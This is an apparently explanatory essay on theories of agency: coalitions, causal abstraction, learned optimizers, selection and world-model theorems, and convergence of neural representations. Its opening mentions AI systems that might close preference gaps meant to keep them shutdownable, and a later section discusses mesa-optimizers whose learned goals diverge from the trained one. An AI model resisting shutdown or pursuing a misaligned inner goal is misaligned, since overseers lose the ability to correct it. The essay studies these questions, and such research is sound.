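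So a group whose members can make binding contracts has a reason to turn itself into a single utility maximiser. This matters for Elliott Thornley's proposal to make AI systems easier to shut down by leaving gaps in their preferences, because the systems might have a reason to close the gaps. *Why Not Subagents?* presents the argument as informal and lists several weaknesses. For example, the argument assumes that John and David expect the same offers, and that they think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Ann, Ben and Cara would gain nothing from such a contract, since no city is better than another for all three.

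*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* presents the remaining disagreement. One speaker holds that competition removes systems that others can drain of resources, but creates no similar pressure against preferences that depend on the past. The other expects capable AI systems to also stop passing up free gains. For human groups, the answer probably depends on how easily members can write and enforce contracts. Most economists deny that real markets act like a single agent, which suggests that many of the necessary contracts don't exist.

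### Ngo's coalitions

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants a theory of agency that holds at every scale, from a country to a company to the competing desires in one person's mind. He starts from a problem with the standard way of merging agents, which is to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value every slice equally. The merged agent gives the whole cake to whoever's utility has more weight. If the weights are equal, every way of dividing the cake scores the same. The merged agent therefore never has a reason to prefer a fair division.

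A critic replied that if a merged agent can't make one member better off without making another worse off, it must act as if it maximised some weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo answers that Alice and Bob could lie about their utilities while bargaining, or break the agreement once it goes against them. He thinks they would do better to agree on a procedure that neither has a reason to cheat, such as letting one cut the cake and the other choose.

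He therefore describes an agent as a coalition whose members use a prediction market, an auction and a vote. The market's prices would be the coalition's beliefs, the auction would decide who carries out a plan, and the result of the vote would be the coalition's goals. He favours settling the vote by drawing one ballot at random. With one ballot each, Ann, Ben and Cara would each have a one in three chance of getting their favourite city, so the firm would no longer cycle between cities.

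Researchers have formalised versions of several of these procedures, but nobody has proved Ngo's central conjecture that ideal bargainers would often arrive at something like this arrangement. Ngo calls the work vague and tentative.

### When joining helps every member

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove results about a simpler kind of coalition. Each member i is a probability distribution P_i over outcomes, which represents both what it expects and what it favours. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. The coalition is a distribution of the same type:

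P(o) = (1/Z) · Π_i P_i(o)^β_i.

The weights β_i add up to one, and Z makes the outcome probabilities add up to one. A member benefits from joining if its average utility is higher under P than under its own P_i.

For example, suppose two members with equal weights both give plan 1 a probability of 90%. One gives plan 2 a probability of 9% and plan 3 a probability of 1%, and the other does the reverse. The coalition gives plan 1 a probability of about 94% and each of the others about 3%. Each member's average utility rises from −0.36 to −0.32, because the coalition is more likely than either member to choose the plan they agree on. If the coalition averaged their probabilities instead, plan 1 would stay at 90%, and each member's average utility would fall to −0.45.

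Lee and colleagues prove that simple averaging can never make some members better off without making others worse off. With only two possible outcomes, their own rule has the same limit when two members disagree. If one member gives the first outcome 80% and the other gives it 90%, the coalition gives it about 86%, which is better for the first member and worse for the second. With three or more outcomes, their rule can make every member better off, as in the example.

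This theory meets Kulveit's requirement that parts and wholes be of the same type. It also fits a common neural network design that adds up scores from several parts before converting the total into probabilities. But because the members' distributions are fixed, the theory has no obvious way to express a firm's wish for more loyal employees.

The theory is also not straightforward to apply at several levels, because a coalition that benefits a member may not benefit that member's own parts. *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (2025) describes a similar problem with responsibility, which doesn't necessarily carry over from a group to a smaller group within it or a larger group containing it.

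### When an outsider can treat a group as one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, define a group as an agent if a model with one rational, goal-directed agent is a valid causal abstraction of the model with all the members. The two models must therefore match under interventions as well as in ordinary behaviour.

They apply this to actor-critic systems, which Kenton and colleagues had described both as two agents and as one without explaining why both descriptions were legitimate. If the critic's predictions are accurate, the action with the highest predicted reward also has the highest actual reward. If the rewards change, the predictions change, and the actor's choice changes with them. A model of one agent seeking reward therefore predicts what the pair will do, even though the actor aims only for a high prediction and the critic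 only for an accurate one.

Any behaviour is rational for an agent that values all outcomes equally, so the definition needs another condition. Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its policy changes in some circumstances. This excludes a rock, but read literally, it would still allow Ann, Ben and Cara's firm to count as an agent that values all three cities equally and happens to respond to floods.

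Some groups count as agents under one standard of rationality but not under another. Jørgensen and colleagues also use their framework to score how fully different voting mechanisms turn voters into a single agent, so a group can be an agent to a degree.

### One firm, several models

Observers who agree that a firm is an agent may still disagree about what kind. For example, one analyst describes the automated firm as a market, another as a predictive system and a third as a utility maximiser. Hallgren (2026) argues in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* that we should choose between such models by how well they predict behaviour and how much they compress it.

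Hallgren's main example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. A control theorist models it as a network of feedback loops and expects no learning from one trial to the next. A developmental biologist sees many cooperating parts and expects it to adapt to new kinds of disturbance. Experiments can test both predictions. He reports that different models do best in different contexts, and concludes that none of them is simply wrong.

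Similar tests could distinguish the three models of the firm. If the firm is a market, moving money between divisions should change what it buys even though its total budget stays the same, whereas a utility maximiser would buy the same things as before. A predictive system, in the sense used in active inference, acts to make its firmest predictions come true. If it were committed to a higher sales forecast, it would try to sell more even when the extra sales earned nothing, which a profit-maximising firm would not do.

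The model that compresses best can depend on the amount of data. Suppose a utility model takes 200 bits to write down, and correcting its errors about one year of the firm's decisions takes another 900. A market model takes 1,000 bits, plus 300 for corrections. The utility model is shorter for that year, at 1,100 bits against 1,300. Over ten years with the same rate of errors, the market model is shorter, at 4,000 bits against 9,200. Two analysts might therefore prefer different models only because one is trying to explain much more of the firm's behaviour.

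Two of the models could also be correct at the same time. If the divisions trade with one another and have signed enough contracts of the kind John and David made, the firm is internally a market but acts like a utility maximiser. An analyst could not tell which model was right from the firm's choices alone, and would have to look at how the divisions reach them.

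## Why varied training may produce agents

Developers can train an AI system without deciding how it will choose its actions. Thane Ruthenis argues in *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* (2022) that sufficiently varied training will tend to produce a system that searches for actions that achieve a goal. Ruthenis labels the argument speculative. It applies the natural abstraction hypothesis to what a system learns to do, whereas Wentworth mostly applied it to what a system learns about the world.

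### A thousand games

Like Wentworth's work on embedded agents, the argument starts from the fact that a system smaller than its environment has to keep summaries of it. Ruthenis adds that a network learns general features only where its training varies. If the rules never change, tricks that work only under those rules are good enough. This idea comes from a study of a network playing the video game CoinRun.

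Suppose a system has to learn 1,000 games with different rules. It could store a separate set of tricks for each game, plus cues for telling the games apart, but this would take a lot of memory and leave it with no tricks for game 1,001. A summary of these sets would take less memory. The tricks differ from game to game, so the summary has to leave them out and keep only what the sets have in common, which is that each one wins its game. Ruthenis concludes that the summary is a system that takes any set of rules and picks actions because they lead to winning.

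A single environment poses the same problem if it has many levels of description. Chemistry follows from physics, but molecules behave so differently from particles that they need their own rules of thumb. Trigonometry follows from the axioms of set theory, but people who use the cosine function treat it as an object with its own properties and ignore the axioms. Each level is like another game, and a system exploring the environment can't know in advance how many levels it will meet. It has to work out new rules for itself, and Ruthenis doubts that it could tell how well it was doing without an internal goal. Ruthenis concludes that any sufficiently powerful AI system will search for actions that serve a goal, even if its developers train it only on mathematics.

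### From winning to searching

Most of these premises are plausible, but the step from "what the specialists share is winning" to "the system contains a search for winning actions" doesn't follow. "Wins its game" describes a result, and nobody can choose a chess move just by knowing that good players win. Ruthenis admits to stretching the term "abstraction" here, and compares the step to generalising from 1 + 1 = 2 × 1 and 2 + 2 = 2 × 2 to n + n = 2n. But anyone can calculate with that formula, whereas a system whose only summary of the specialists is that they win would still need a method for choosing actions.

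Search is one such method, but there are others. Suppose there are 1,000 games in which two players take turns removing between 1 and k counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Each game has a different k. A player could search through the possible moves and replies, or could divide the number of counters by k + 1 and remove as many counters as the remainder. With 17 counters and k = 4, the remainder is 2, so the player takes 2 and leaves 15. Whatever the opponent does, the player can then bring the pile down to 10, 5 and finally 0. If the remainder is 0, every move loses against a perfect opponent, so the player may as well take one. This rule wins from every winnable position in all 1,000 games, and in new games with other values of k, without considering what any move leads to.

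If the game changed so that taking the last counter meant losing, the fixed rule would still give the same moves, while a search program that knew about the change would find different ones. The fixed rule alone would therefore not be an agent under Kenton and colleagues' causal test.

So the argument also needs the premise that the games have little in common except that someone can win them. Chess, poker and football come closer to this than the counter games do. Even with such games, a system might learn partial skills that many of them reward, such as anticipating an opponent, and combine them without searching. The case for search is strongest when none of the stored skills fits a new game.

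The claim about internal goals has a similar gap. A system that encounters a new level of description can check whether it has understood the rules by seeing whether its predictions come true. This gives it a standard of success for its predictions, but not for what happens in the world.

### When a learned search pays for itself

Ruthenis builds on *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. This is a trained system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective stored inside it. The definition depends on the system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because the search for a way to do that was carried out by its designer.

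Their toy model measures optimisation in bits. Each bit halves the number of remaining options, so picking one option out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. The model has four quantities:

- P is the number of bits that training can apply in total.
- N is the number of situations the system will face, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- x is the number of bits of search that the trained system does in each situation.
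- f(x) is the number of bits that training must spend to produce a system capable of that much search.

Training spends f(x) bits on building the search and the rest on tuning the system's habits. It has to divide the tuning among all N situations, but the system can direct its whole search at the situation it is in. The best x is the one that maximises

(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P = 100 and f(x) = x². With four situations, the best choice is x = 2. The search uses 4 bits of the training budget, which leaves 96 for tuning, or 24 per situation. The search adds 2 bits in each situation, for a total of 26. Tuning alone would give 25, so the search makes little difference. With 20 situations, the best choice is x = 10. The search then uses the whole training budget and gives 10 bits per situation, compared with 5 from tuning alone. For N situations, the advantage of search is N/4 bits per situation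 up to N = 20. Beyond that, x stays at 10 because the search already uses the whole budget, while the bits from tuning alone keep falling, to 1 per situation at N = 100.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that every situation needs its own policy. The 1,000 counter games share one rule, so N is effectively 1, and the best possible search would raise the total only from 100 to 100.25. Hubinger and colleagues concede that N is vague, because one can count situations at different levels of detail. They also assume that the amount of optimization needed to build a search doesn't depend on N. And the formula gives a bit of search the same value as a bit of tuning.

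The model also depends on training finding the best x, which is doubtful. Training usually improves a system in small steps, and half a search algorithm may be useless. Suppose any search uses 40 bits before it does anything, so that f(x) = 40 + x² for any x above zero. With four situations, the best total with search is 16, well below the 25 without it, and search gives a higher total only with 13 or more situations. Even with 20, training might never reach the best x if the first 40 bits bring no improvement.

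A preference for short programs can also favour search, even without varied training. The directions through one long maze may take more memory than a program that can solve any maze, so a strong enough preference could produce a general maze solver from training on a single maze. A penalty on slow programs has the opposite effect, because it favours ready-made habits. Hubinger and colleagues thought that many systems of the time would gain little from search, since developers used far more computation to train them than to run them. They expected search to become more likely in systems that can save intermediate results, as current reasoning models can.

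The toy model does not specify what goal the search would have. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system that developers reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. A system that looks for doors and one that looks for red things earn the same reward. Training on more mazes would not distinguish between the two goals unless some doors were another colour.

### What selection theorems establish

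In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth proposes to replace arguments of this kind with proofs. A selection theorem is a result about which kinds of agent a process such as evolution, training or market competition will favour in a broad class of environments. He wants such theorems to reveal the "type signature" of an agent, which covers what parts the agent has and how to represent them mathematically, what passes between those parts and the environment, and how the parts relate to the physical system. For example, a theorem might establish whether an agent's goal is a utility function, and whether that function ranks bets, states of the world or variables in the agent's world model.

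One existing example is the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to bet. Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time. Staking everything on each toss gives the highest average winnings, but the chance of surviving 20 tosses without going bankrupt is about 1 in 27,000. Staking a fifth of one's money each time gives the fastest long-run growth, and typically multiplies the money by about 7.5 over 100 tosses. In the long run, gamblers who do this almost certainly end up richer than those who stake any other fixed fraction. They bet as if they were maximising the expected logarithm of their money. The theorem applies whether they calculated the stake or are just in the habit of betting a fifth.

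Coherence theorems, another of Wentworth's examples, imply that a strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility if no other strategy is at least as good in every possible world and better in some. He thinks their assumptions don't fit real agents, because the theorems treat the available bets as given from outside and usually ignore an agent's internal state. Ignoring internal state makes them fail for markets whose choices depend on the past. One commenter added that coherence alone doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour, because any behaviour fits some invented goal unless there is a further assumption, such as the existence of a resource, like money, that the agent doesn't value for its own sake.

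Wentworth also suggested looking for patterns in biology that someone could turn into theorems. For example, organisms that stay in one place rarely develop brains. A reader who returned to the essay a couple of years later had seen little further research on selection theorems, but researchers have since proved at least one substantial result of this type.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

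The good regulator theorem of 1970, also on Wentworth's list, shows that under strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that this is much weaker than what the theorem is supposed to show, which is that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. For example, a controller that always does the same thing has a deterministic policy.

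Their own theorem is about systems that receive a goal as an input. The environment must have a finite number of states, fixed rules and at least two actions, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent sees the exact state and doesn't choose at random. A goal is a chain of up to n steps, such as eventually going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such chains. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If δ = 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

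A researcher can then work out the effects of any action by offering the agent pairs of goals. Suppose a button opens a door with probability p. The researcher gives a robot the choice between two goals:

- turn left, then press the button ten times and see the door open at most k times
- turn right, then press the button ten times and see the door open more than k times

The researcher only needs to see the robot's first move, which commits it to one of the goals. If p = 0.3, the door has a 38% chance of opening at most twice in 10 presses and a 65% chance of opening at most three times. A perfect robot therefore turns right when k = 2 and left when k = 3. The researcher estimates p by taking the value half a step below the switching point, which gives (3 − ½)/10 = 0.25. With 100 presses, the robot switches at k = 30, and the estimate is 0.295.

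The method still works if the robot is somewhat incompetent. With δ = 0.2, the robot still has to switch at k = 3, because at each k the less likely goal is less than 80% as likely as the other. With δ = 0.5, either choice is good enough when k is 2 or 3, so the first left turn can come at k = 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate can be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error satisfies

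|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where p̂ is the estimate. A goal with 100 presses has n = 201 steps, one for the first move and two for each press and its result. With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is then at most 0.048. Halving this takes goals about four times as long. If the door opens only once in a thousand presses, the bound is 0.003, which is three times the probability itself, so a competent agent can be quite wrong about rare events.

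Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a world model. If every action has the same effects, every choice is equally good for the next step, whatever those effects are. The agent's choices therefore can't place any limit on the probabilities of those effects.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. The average error fell from 0.171, with the least training and the shortest goals, to 0.031, with the most training and much longer goals. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing. Because the researchers had built the agents to learn an explicit world model and plan with it, the test shows that the procedure can recover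 a world model known to be there, but not that agents built without one will acquire one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state. For these agents, δ must be below one half, because an agent that chooses between the two goals by coin toss succeeds at least half as often as a perfect agent, yet its choices reveal nothing.

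Cifuentes also shows that simpler questions are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The researcher can ask the robot for either one opening or some number of failures in a row. If p = 0.3, a perfect robot prefers three failures (34%) to one opening (30%), but prefers one opening to four failures (24%). From these two answers, the researcher can infer that p is between 0.276 and 0.318. As the goals get longer, the error bound for such questions shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, which is faster than the 1/√n of the original theorem.

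### Why a world model is less than a search or a goal

A weather model predicts rain equally well for a farmer who wants it and a hiker who doesn't. To act on the forecast, each also needs a preference and a way to compare plans. In these theorems the researcher supplies the goal with every question, so the results don't show that the agent has any goal of its own. They also don't show that it searches. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

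Cifuentes's proof illustrates the gap. Only the robot's first move requires any knowledge. After that, it can wander at random and still do as well as any other agent, because it will eventually reach the button and the goals have no time limit. The result might therefore fail if slow success counted for less. If the goals concerned the agent's observations rather than the true state of the world, an agent that couldn't tell any states apart could succeed as often as possible without knowing how the world works. Many practical tasks have deadlines or depend on what someone can observe, so it isn't clear how much the theorem covers outside its own test goals.

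The world model may also lack knowledge about causes. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer always come on in the same step. An agent can pursue any goal involving them if it knows how likely each combination is. It would need to know whether the lamp sets off the buzzer only if somebody removed the lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

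### Does agent-like behaviour require agent-like parts?

The agent structure problem is whether a system that behaves like an agent in a wide range of situations must be built like one, with a world model, a planner and a goal as separate parts. The world-model theorem doesn't exclude Altair's look-up tables, which have none of these parts. A table that listed a good first move for every goal would contain the same information about the environment, and a researcher could extract it in the same way.

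The table needn't be very large. The proof uses only a small set of goals, about one for each combination of starting state, action, result and value of k. With 20 states, 5 actions and 100 presses, the table would hold 20 × 5 × 20 × 100 = 200,000 first moves. A system that looked up its first move in this table and then acted at random would pass every test in the proof without any planning. It would do very badly at most other goals, and a table that covered all of them would be impossibly large, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their length.

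Limiting the length of the system's description, as Altair suggested, rules out large tables but still allows some systems that have no planner. For example, the rule for the counter games is shorter than any search program and wins whenever a win is possible, but it has no part that predicts the opponent's replies.

Modelling and planning can also be present but mixed together. Suppose a program has to decide how long before a train to leave for the station. It considers two models, one in which the journey takes 20 minutes and one in which it takes 40, and past journeys fit the second three times as well. A program with separate parts would first calculate probabilities of 25% and 75%, then choose the time with the smallest expected squared error, which is 35 minutes. A mixed program starts with any time and repeatedly adjusts it, with a pull of 1 towards 20 minutes and a pull of 3 towards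 40. It also settles on 35 minutes, but it never stores a forecast, so its memory afterwards contains only a time to leave.

A programmer could rewrite many neatly divided agents in this way, so an agent doesn't need separate parts for modelling and planning to behave well. The counterexample is limited, though, because the mixed program still uses models of the journey and weighs them by how well they fit, even if it never combines them into one belief. It will also generally need more computation, because it has to return to the models every time it adjusts the plan. Whether the most efficient program must keep modelling and planning separate is an open question.

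Varied training gives some reason to expect a system to become an agent with separate world models, goals and a planner. A system that faces 50 goals in each of 50 environments could store 2,500 policies, or it could store 50 world models and 50 goals and use the same planner for all of them. This saving depends on both the goals and the environments varying. With only one goal across the 50 environments, the system needs either 50 policies or 50 world models, and the policies may well be simpler.

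The world-model theorems of 2025 and 2026, like the theorem about natural latents, show what information is present but not how the system arranges it, so they don't establish whether the system uses one world model for all its goals or a separate policy for each. An experimenter could get some evidence by blocking one door and letting the system discover this while it pursues a single goal. If all its goals draw on the same world model, its routes for the other 49 goals should change as well. A system with separate policies would have to rediscover the blocked door for each goal.

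## Whether trained systems share abstractions

A theorem can guarantee that two systems contain the same information, but researchers have to look inside the systems to find out whether they organise it similarly. This is possible with neural networks because researchers can record all the internal activity. Most of these comparisons use photographs and captions, so they provide direct evidence about concepts like "dog" and "car" but only indirect evidence about the concept of an agent.

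### Comparing networks by their neighbours

For each input, a layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called a representation. Comparing two networks' lists number by number is pointless, because the lists may have different lengths and the fifth number in one needn't have anything to do with the fifth in the other. But one can compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, did this by counting shared neighbours:

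score = (1/n) · Σ_i |A_k(i) ∩ B_k(i)| / k.

Here n is the number of inputs, and A_k(i) is the set of k inputs whose representations in network A are closest to that of input i. B_k(i) is the corresponding set for network B.

To compare a vision network with a language network, researchers use captioned photographs. Suppose k = 3 and one photograph shows a dog on a beach. The vision network's three nearest photographs show another dog, a wolf and a horse on a beach. The language network's three nearest captions describe that other dog, a cat and a child on a beach. The networks share one of three neighbours, so this photograph scores 1/3. The overall score is the average over all the photographs. Unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average for n photographs, which is about 0.01 when k = 10 and n = 1,024.

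Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data, for different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision networks and found that the ones that did well on more tasks resembled each other more. When they compared vision networks with language networks on images and captions from Wikipedia, better language models matched the vision networks more closely. The highest score was only 0.16, meaning that the two networks shared an average of 1.6 out of 10 nearest neighbours, about 16 times chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or real disagreement.

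They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence, for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one image and one description. Some networks learn by telling which observations occur together. With enough data, such a network's similarity between observations a and b approaches, up to a constant,

log( P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ).

For example, if beaches and parasols each appear in 10% of scenes, and together in 5%, the value is log 5 ≈ 1.6. A language network would learn the same value if captions mentioned everything in the scene. But suppose writers mention only one in five parasols on beaches, because they find them too obvious, and every parasol elsewhere. The value then falls to about 0.5. Huh and colleagues recognise that their proof doesn't cover observations that lose information, as nearly all captions do.

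### Corrections and replications

Some of the early evidence for convergence came from flaws in the measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that several popular similarity measures give higher scores to networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers, even when the networks are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score.

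To correct the scores, they shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the photographs, and repeat the whole analysis many times. They then set the zero point at a score that few of the shuffled versions exceed. If that score is 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. One common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall arrangement of all the inputs. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. As the language models' ability increased, the paired networks matched more closely in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart they are.

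Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the agreement on neighbours is very precise. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest are the nearest 1%, so two networks can agree on the neighbours of a car picture just because the set contains few other cars. With millions of pictures, a vision network might find cars in the same pose while a language network finds captions about the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million, the vision-language score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on sets of a million or more. The vision-language score stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the set.

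This is stronger evidence against a single shared representation than against the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis requires observers to share concepts such as "car", but it doesn't require them to rank all cars by similarity in the same way.

Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models don't continue the upward trend of 2024 on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute part of this to poor captions. They compared the scores of 21 language models on a general knowledge test with how well the models matched a vision network. The correlation was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written for the purpose. It was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length.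 Scores on mathematics problems did not correlate significantly with the match to the vision network.

With good captions, some pairs of vision and language networks shared more than 3 in 10 neighbours, compared with about 5 in 10 for two networks of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues used only 1,024 captioned examples at a time, so their results don't answer the objection about fine detail. They also pooled older and newer models in their correlation, so it is weak evidence that the newest ones are still converging.

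### What networks share before training

Untrained networks can be very similar to each other. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) report an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. In *To Align or Not To Align* (2026), untrained vision networks had an average neighbour overlap of 0.83 when they shared an architecture and about 0.54 when they came from different families. Untrained networks are presumably similar because a network with random weights still tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that two networks have learned the same concept.

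Training changes which features vision networks share. The overlap between trained and untrained networks averaged only 0.19. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) tests how well the features shared by each group predict which objects people find similar. The trained networks' features predicted 43.8% of judgements and the untrained networks' features 35.2%, where guessing would give 33.3%.

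Networks that learn to do the same task equally well don't necessarily form the same representations. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes pairs of small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits from the same data in different orders. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy, within 0.2 percentage points of each other, yet their representations differed measurably. Digit recognition is an easy task with many adequate solutions, so this is weaker evidence about large networks that have to do many things at once.

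### What varied levels teach a network

Networks may learn recognisable concepts only where those concepts are useful in training. *Understanding RL Vision* describes a network that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin while dodging buzzsaws and moving enemies. The game generates the layout of each level at random, but it uses a small set of pictures for the objects, and the rules never change.

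The network has five layers that process the image, and the researchers found features in the third much easier to interpret than those in any other. These features responded to coins, enemies, buzzsaws and the edges of platforms. Earlier layers seemed to have mostly memorised small patterns of colour, and later ones mixed objects together in ways that were hard to decipher. So the interpretable features appeared at the level of objects and their positions, which is also the level of abstraction at which the game varied.

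The researchers then trained networks on fixed sets of levels. Two of the researchers rated the features without being told how many levels each network had been trained on. The table averages the results over two networks, and the last column also averages over both raters.

| Levels in training | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
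| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

One network trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level takes, and it used irrelevant background objects to identify its location.

The researchers propose a diversity hypothesis: if training varies enough at a given level of abstraction, the network will usually develop features at that level that people can interpret, and otherwise it won't. They call it "highly unproven". The ratings of interpretability were subjective. For one of the networks trained on 100 game levels, one rater found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess how many game levels a network had seen, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear.

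Variety probably also has to matter for the task. When the researchers randomised the objects' appearance, their pictures of what individual features detect became no clearer. They suspect the network could still do the task using simple visual shortcuts.

*Agency As a Natural Abstraction* extends this hypothesis from what networks represent to how they choose actions. It also suggests when a network would learn to represent other agents. A CoinRun player can dodge enemies by reacting to their appearance and position. If each level instead had different walls and a rival who wanted the coin, the exit or a fight, memorised movement patterns would be of little use. A network that could tell what the rival wanted, however, could predict its route. The hypothesis therefore predicts that networks will learn an abstraction of agents where training varies both the agents' goals and their surroundings,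 and where predicting the agents improves performance. Written text meets these conditions well, because it describes people with many different aims, and a system that keeps track of them can predict the text more easily.

### Finding a concept and showing that a network uses it

A probe, a small classifier like the one Arghal and colleagues used to read a map from a language model, can find information that a network never uses. Usama and Chang tested this with 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They trained probes to tell from one language model's activity whether its answer would be right, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, but removing the activity they relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share information about correctness without using it. However, always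 guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the shared signal was faint and it isn't surprising that removing it had little effect.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) offers better evidence of shared use. For each word, the researchers find the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then use a rotation to map a word's direction from a text-only model to a model that handles both images and text, and add it to one region of an image. This changes which object the second model reports, but only in that region. However, models that handle images often contain a language model, so the two models may already have been similar.

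The CoinRun researchers tested whether the network used its object features by editing its weights to make it blind to one kind of object. They ran each version on 10,000 levels. Making the network blind to buzzsaws increased the share of levels it lost to them from 0.37% to 12.76%, with no measurable effect on its other abilities. The unedited network lost 32.2% of levels when the buzzsaws were invisible, so the edited network must still have had some way of detecting them.

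A second edit made the network blind to enemies moving left, and the share of levels lost to them rose from 0.16% to 4.69%. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to finding a feature that represents another agent, though not very close. The network receives one frame at a time and has no memory, but every enemy has a white trail, which probably shows which way it is moving. A feature that detects the direction of movement doesn't represent a goal, and an enemy that only moves back and forth may not have one.

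A convincing test of whether a model represents another agent's belief would use a false belief, because a true one is hard to distinguish from the facts. Suppose a language model reads that Anna left her keys in a drawer and Ben moved them to a shelf while she was out. A probe would have to find both "drawer" as the place where Anna thinks the keys are and "shelf" as the place where they are. To test whether the model uses its representation of Anna's belief, an experimenter could change "drawer" to "fridge" in that representation. The model should then predict that Anna will look in the fridge, but still answer that the keys are on the shelf. If Anna is looking for her umbrella instead, the edit should not change where the model predicts she will go, because her belief about the keys matters only if she wants them.

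Passing this test would show that the model combines Anna's beliefs with her goals to predict her actions, but not that it has a general abstraction of agents. For that, similar edits would also have to work for a dog looking for a bone or a robot looking for a spare part. Two models could both pass this test even if each used separate mechanisms for people, dogs and robots.

### Shared data and shared designs

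Networks may share abstractions because people made their training data. Photographers usually point their cameras at a dog, not at the grass beside it, and then write captions about the dog, so both the photographs and the captions already reflect human concepts. Many networks also have similar architectures and training methods. The shared abstractions could therefore come from these human choices, and wouldn't imply that a very different mind would reach the same concepts.

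This explanation accounts for agreement on broad categories about as well as the natural abstraction hypothesis does. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that what vision and language models have in common reflects subtle human judgements, which both explanations predict. Both could be right, since human concepts may themselves be natural abstractions.

Architecture clearly has some influence. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three language models of one type had higher CKA scores with each other than with a model of another type, although neighbour overlap didn't separate the two groups. The researchers say they don't have the data to decide between the possible explanations. But architecture can't account for everything, because in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across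 Models and Modalities* (2026), trained networks agree on a measure where untrained ones score near zero. The paper acknowledges that large models can't have completely independent training data, and says that how to separate the effects of shared data from those of shared world structure is an open question.

Some experiments address part of this question. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) varies how much networks' datasets and tasks overlap, and Usama and Chang cite evidence that both kinds of overlap cause similarity. Deciding between the explanations would also require knowing how much similarity remains when networks share a world but none of the human choices about what to record.

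*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares networks trained on molecules, materials and proteins rather than photographs and captions, and finds that their representations become more alike as their performance improves. This is good evidence that convergence doesn't depend on human descriptions of everyday objects. But people still chose which molecules to include and what the networks should predict, and the comparison doesn't test whether networks represent agents in similar ways.

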